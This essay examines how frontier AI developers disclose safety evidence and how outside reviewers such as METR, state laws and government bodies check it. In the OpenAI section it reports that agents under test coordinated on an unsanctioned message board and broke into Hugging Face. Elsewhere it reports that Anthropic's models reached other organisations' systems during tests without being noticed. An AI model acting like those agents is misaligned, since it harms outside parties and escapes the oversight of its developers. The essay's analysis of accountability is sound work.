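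METR saw the questions themselves. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to choose it. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given a negative answer, and it wrote its final review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report to make this clear. Any careful reader could have found the five changed answers, but discovering this problem with one of them required inside access.

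Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a much more serious problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons had not run on its platforms for paid human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic searched those conversations and found no clear misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the earlier report hadn't considered these platforms.

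The company deserves credit for disclosing this, because outsiders could not have discovered it. The episode also shows the limits of a published argument, since readers in February could have examined every step in Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons and still missed a gap that the company itself had not noticed.

Anthropic also redacted one incident in the August report completely. It had one of its own models review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. The review calls the redacted incident one of the most informative about how the company's models behave, and argues that Anthropic could have described it in general terms. Anthropic's own model is not an independent reviewer, but readers now know from its review that something important is missing.

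Because Anthropic's thresholds are public, readers could also see it change one. Its rule about novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that replacing experts was the main danger but worried that the new rule ignored other routes to a weapon. He couldn't have made this criticism if both versions had been secret, as the NSA's threshold is. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the rule back.

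OpenAI's most revealing disclosures of the summer concerned an attack in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

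| | Anthropic's risk reports | METR's report on the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Risk ratings, the argument, test results and some failures | Sequence of events, how agents cooperated and samples of their reasoning |
| Redacted | Commercially sensitive passages and one whole incident | Some quantities and most of the raw quotations |
| Absent | Much of what Anthropic told METR privately | How the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked |
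| Changed after outside comment | The argument in the sabotage report | The amount of evidence OpenAI supplied |

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report before and after it was revised, which makes the review an unusually clear case of outside comment changing a safety document. METR received the report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and says that Anthropic made the revisions in response to its review. The overall risk rating stayed the same, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before METR began, so the comments improved the explanation of a decision the company had already made.

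The comments also came from an invited expert, whereas outside critics such as thezvi can only use what Anthropic publishes. He found some of the company's claims about hidden misbehaviour hard to evaluate, but he could still point out a weakness in its argument that monitoring would catch badly behaved models. Anthropic's models had reached other organisations' systems during tests, and the company didn't notice until it reviewed old records after the OpenAI incident.

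That review is evidence that disclosure by one company can change a decision at another. Anthropic began reading its own test records on 23 July, soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reported three incidents. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked which models and dates the 141,006 reviewed tests covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones, then complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

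### What the law makes developers disclose

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that the companies' safety policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

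State officials receive more information than the public does. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, from which people may learn how common such incidents are but not which companies were involved.

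New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows the Californian model, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 addresses similar issues.

The EU's code of practice, which went through three public drafts, relies more on the regulator. Developers who sign its safety chapter send their safety framework and a report on each of the riskiest models to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material. The AI Office may therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the European public could see less than people in California.

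None of these laws lets the public comment on a model's safety evidence before the model is released. Their main benefit is that they turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. SB 53, for example, prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But these legal duties also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A company can be penalised for breaking a commitment to monitor all internal use of its models, but it would be very hard to prove that it broke a commitment to monitor that use "appropriately".

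### Reviewers who can read the secret parts

A cleared reviewer is a person or body allowed to see secret material and expected to check it on behalf of people who can't. Governments have used such reviewers for decades, and AI companies are now trying them.

| Reviewer | Access | Who can limit or end the review | Power to publish | What it helped to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | Classified files | The president | Reports, without classified material | Limits on phone-record searches |
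| Advocates before the US surveillance court | Whatever the court considers relevant | The court | None | The FBI's search rules |
| British special advocates | Secret evidence in one case | The government appoints them and the court sets limits | None | The detention of a terrorism suspect |
| METR at Anthropic | Unredacted report and private answers | Anthropic | Reviews, subject to a veto | The sabotage report |
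| METR at OpenAI | About 1,300 records of agents' activity | OpenAI | A report, subject to redactions | The evidence OpenAI supplied |
| Embedded evaluators | From inside the company | The companies | Depends on the agreements | Nothing known yet |

PCLOB has the strongest record, because its review of the NSA's phone records programme probably influenced President Obama's limits on searches. The law required the board to have members from both parties, but that didn't stop President Trump from removing its three Democratic members in January 2025. The one remaining member fell short of the three needed for a quorum, so PCLOB could no longer issue reports or start new investigations as a board. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful in May, but an appeal court put that ruling on hold. The removals came the year before Congress had to decide again whether to renew Section 702, when an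 independent account of the programme would have been especially useful.

The outside lawyers who appear before the US surveillance court have a narrower job. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides that this isn't appropriate. In 2018, after hearing from such lawyers, the court rejected the FBI's rules for searching data collected under Section 702. The government appealed and lost. FBI staff then had to record a reason before reading the contents of messages found by a search about an American. The public didn't learn of the dispute until officials released the rulings in 2019. The lawyers helped change a general rule without public involvement, but only because Congress had given them a role after the Snowden leaks.

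British special advocates are barristers with security clearance who represent people in hearings those people can't attend. Once advocates have seen the secret evidence, they usually can't discuss it with the person they represent without the court's permission. For example, an advocate may read that the man she represents attended a meeting on a certain date, but be unable to ask him where he was that day.

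The special advocate system can still work. A Libyan man known as M had been detained without trial since 2002 as a suspected terrorist. In 2004 a tribunal heard the secret evidence, with special advocates arguing on his behalf, and ruled that there were no reasonable grounds for suspecting him. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and Lord Woolf, the senior judge, cited the case as proof that special advocates could help a detainee get justice. The advocates changed a particular decision, which is rare in the history of secret government. Their advantage over AI reviewers such as METR was that the tribunal could order the government to release M, while METR can't order a company to withdraw a model.

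METR had good access in its work at Anthropic but limited control over what it published. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's reviews or veto their publication. It didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was a reworded passage about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. METR wants companies in future reviews to have the right to redact but not to veto.

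METR agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. Its own tests and months of public use without any sign of the danger reassured it. Experience after a release can't justify the release, so METR's agreement is a weaker endorsement than it first appears.

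Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records. When METR reported that the data were incomplete, the company invited it back twice and eventually provided nearly all the relevant records. This is good evidence that a reviewer can increase its access by describing what is missing.

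OpenAI still helped decide what METR would examine. It asked METR to consider whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, a finding that might make the company look less to blame. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR proposed a fuller inquiry that would try to trace misbehaviour back to particular training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

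A reviewer with full access to the records can also still depend on the company's technology to understand them. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Some of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR didn't catch the model lying, but acknowledged that it might not have noticed a lie.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 could avoid some of these problems. Someone working inside a company for months could notice a weak safeguard before an accident exposes it. METR had already taken part in a smaller exercise of this kind at Anthropic, after an employee there suggested it. Whether the new evaluators have more influence will depend largely on their seeing a model before release and being able to publish objections the company dislikes.

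### Do reviewers depend on those they review?

The obvious criticism is that a reviewer who needs a company's permission to return will be reluctant to offend it, and METR itself provides much of the evidence for this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR said its need for good relations with the companies had affected the process. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

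METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Four companies took part and allowed METR to name them. If a fifth had joined, disliked the findings and left, readers wouldn't know. Even if every published finding is accurate, the companies in such a report may look safer than the industry as a whole, because those with the most to hide could withdraw unnoticed.

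A reader's comment on the report put the criticism more bluntly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true of any single company. After the OpenAI investigation, METR admitted worrying that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and said that this worry had influenced its judgement on drafting and redactions.

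METR's defenders can reply that it does not work for the companies in the ordinary sense, because it takes no payment for risk assessments. It does accept free use of their models, and it used about $400,000 worth of credits to analyse the incident during the OpenAI investigation. The credits are not much like a fee, but METR would have struggled to do the work without them.

METR's record is a better defence of its independence. It wrote that the evidence in a Risk Report was inadequate and published the problem with the staff survey, which an organisation that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. In October 2025 METR also published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of an open model and the company's follow-up, so readers could compare the advice with the response. Outsiders still cannot know how many criticisms METR decided not to make.

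The terms of outside review have also improved. The four companies had no right to approve METR's joint report. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and will be free to publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about it. But the policy requires an outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders largely decide whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but it didn't ask for one of the August report, despite the eleven months without filters.

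The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the federal review of frontier models because the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't rely on AI developers for money.

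This is a good way to check the NSA's technical work. However, the centres rely on government agencies for their contracts, so they might be slow to criticise a decision that the Defense Department wanted. PCLOB had no commercial ties either, and a president disabled it in a few days. Several reviewers with different sources of money and access would be safer. A nonprofit might hesitate to offend a laboratory and a federal centre might hesitate to offend the Pentagon, but a problem would stay hidden only if both had a reason to keep quiet.
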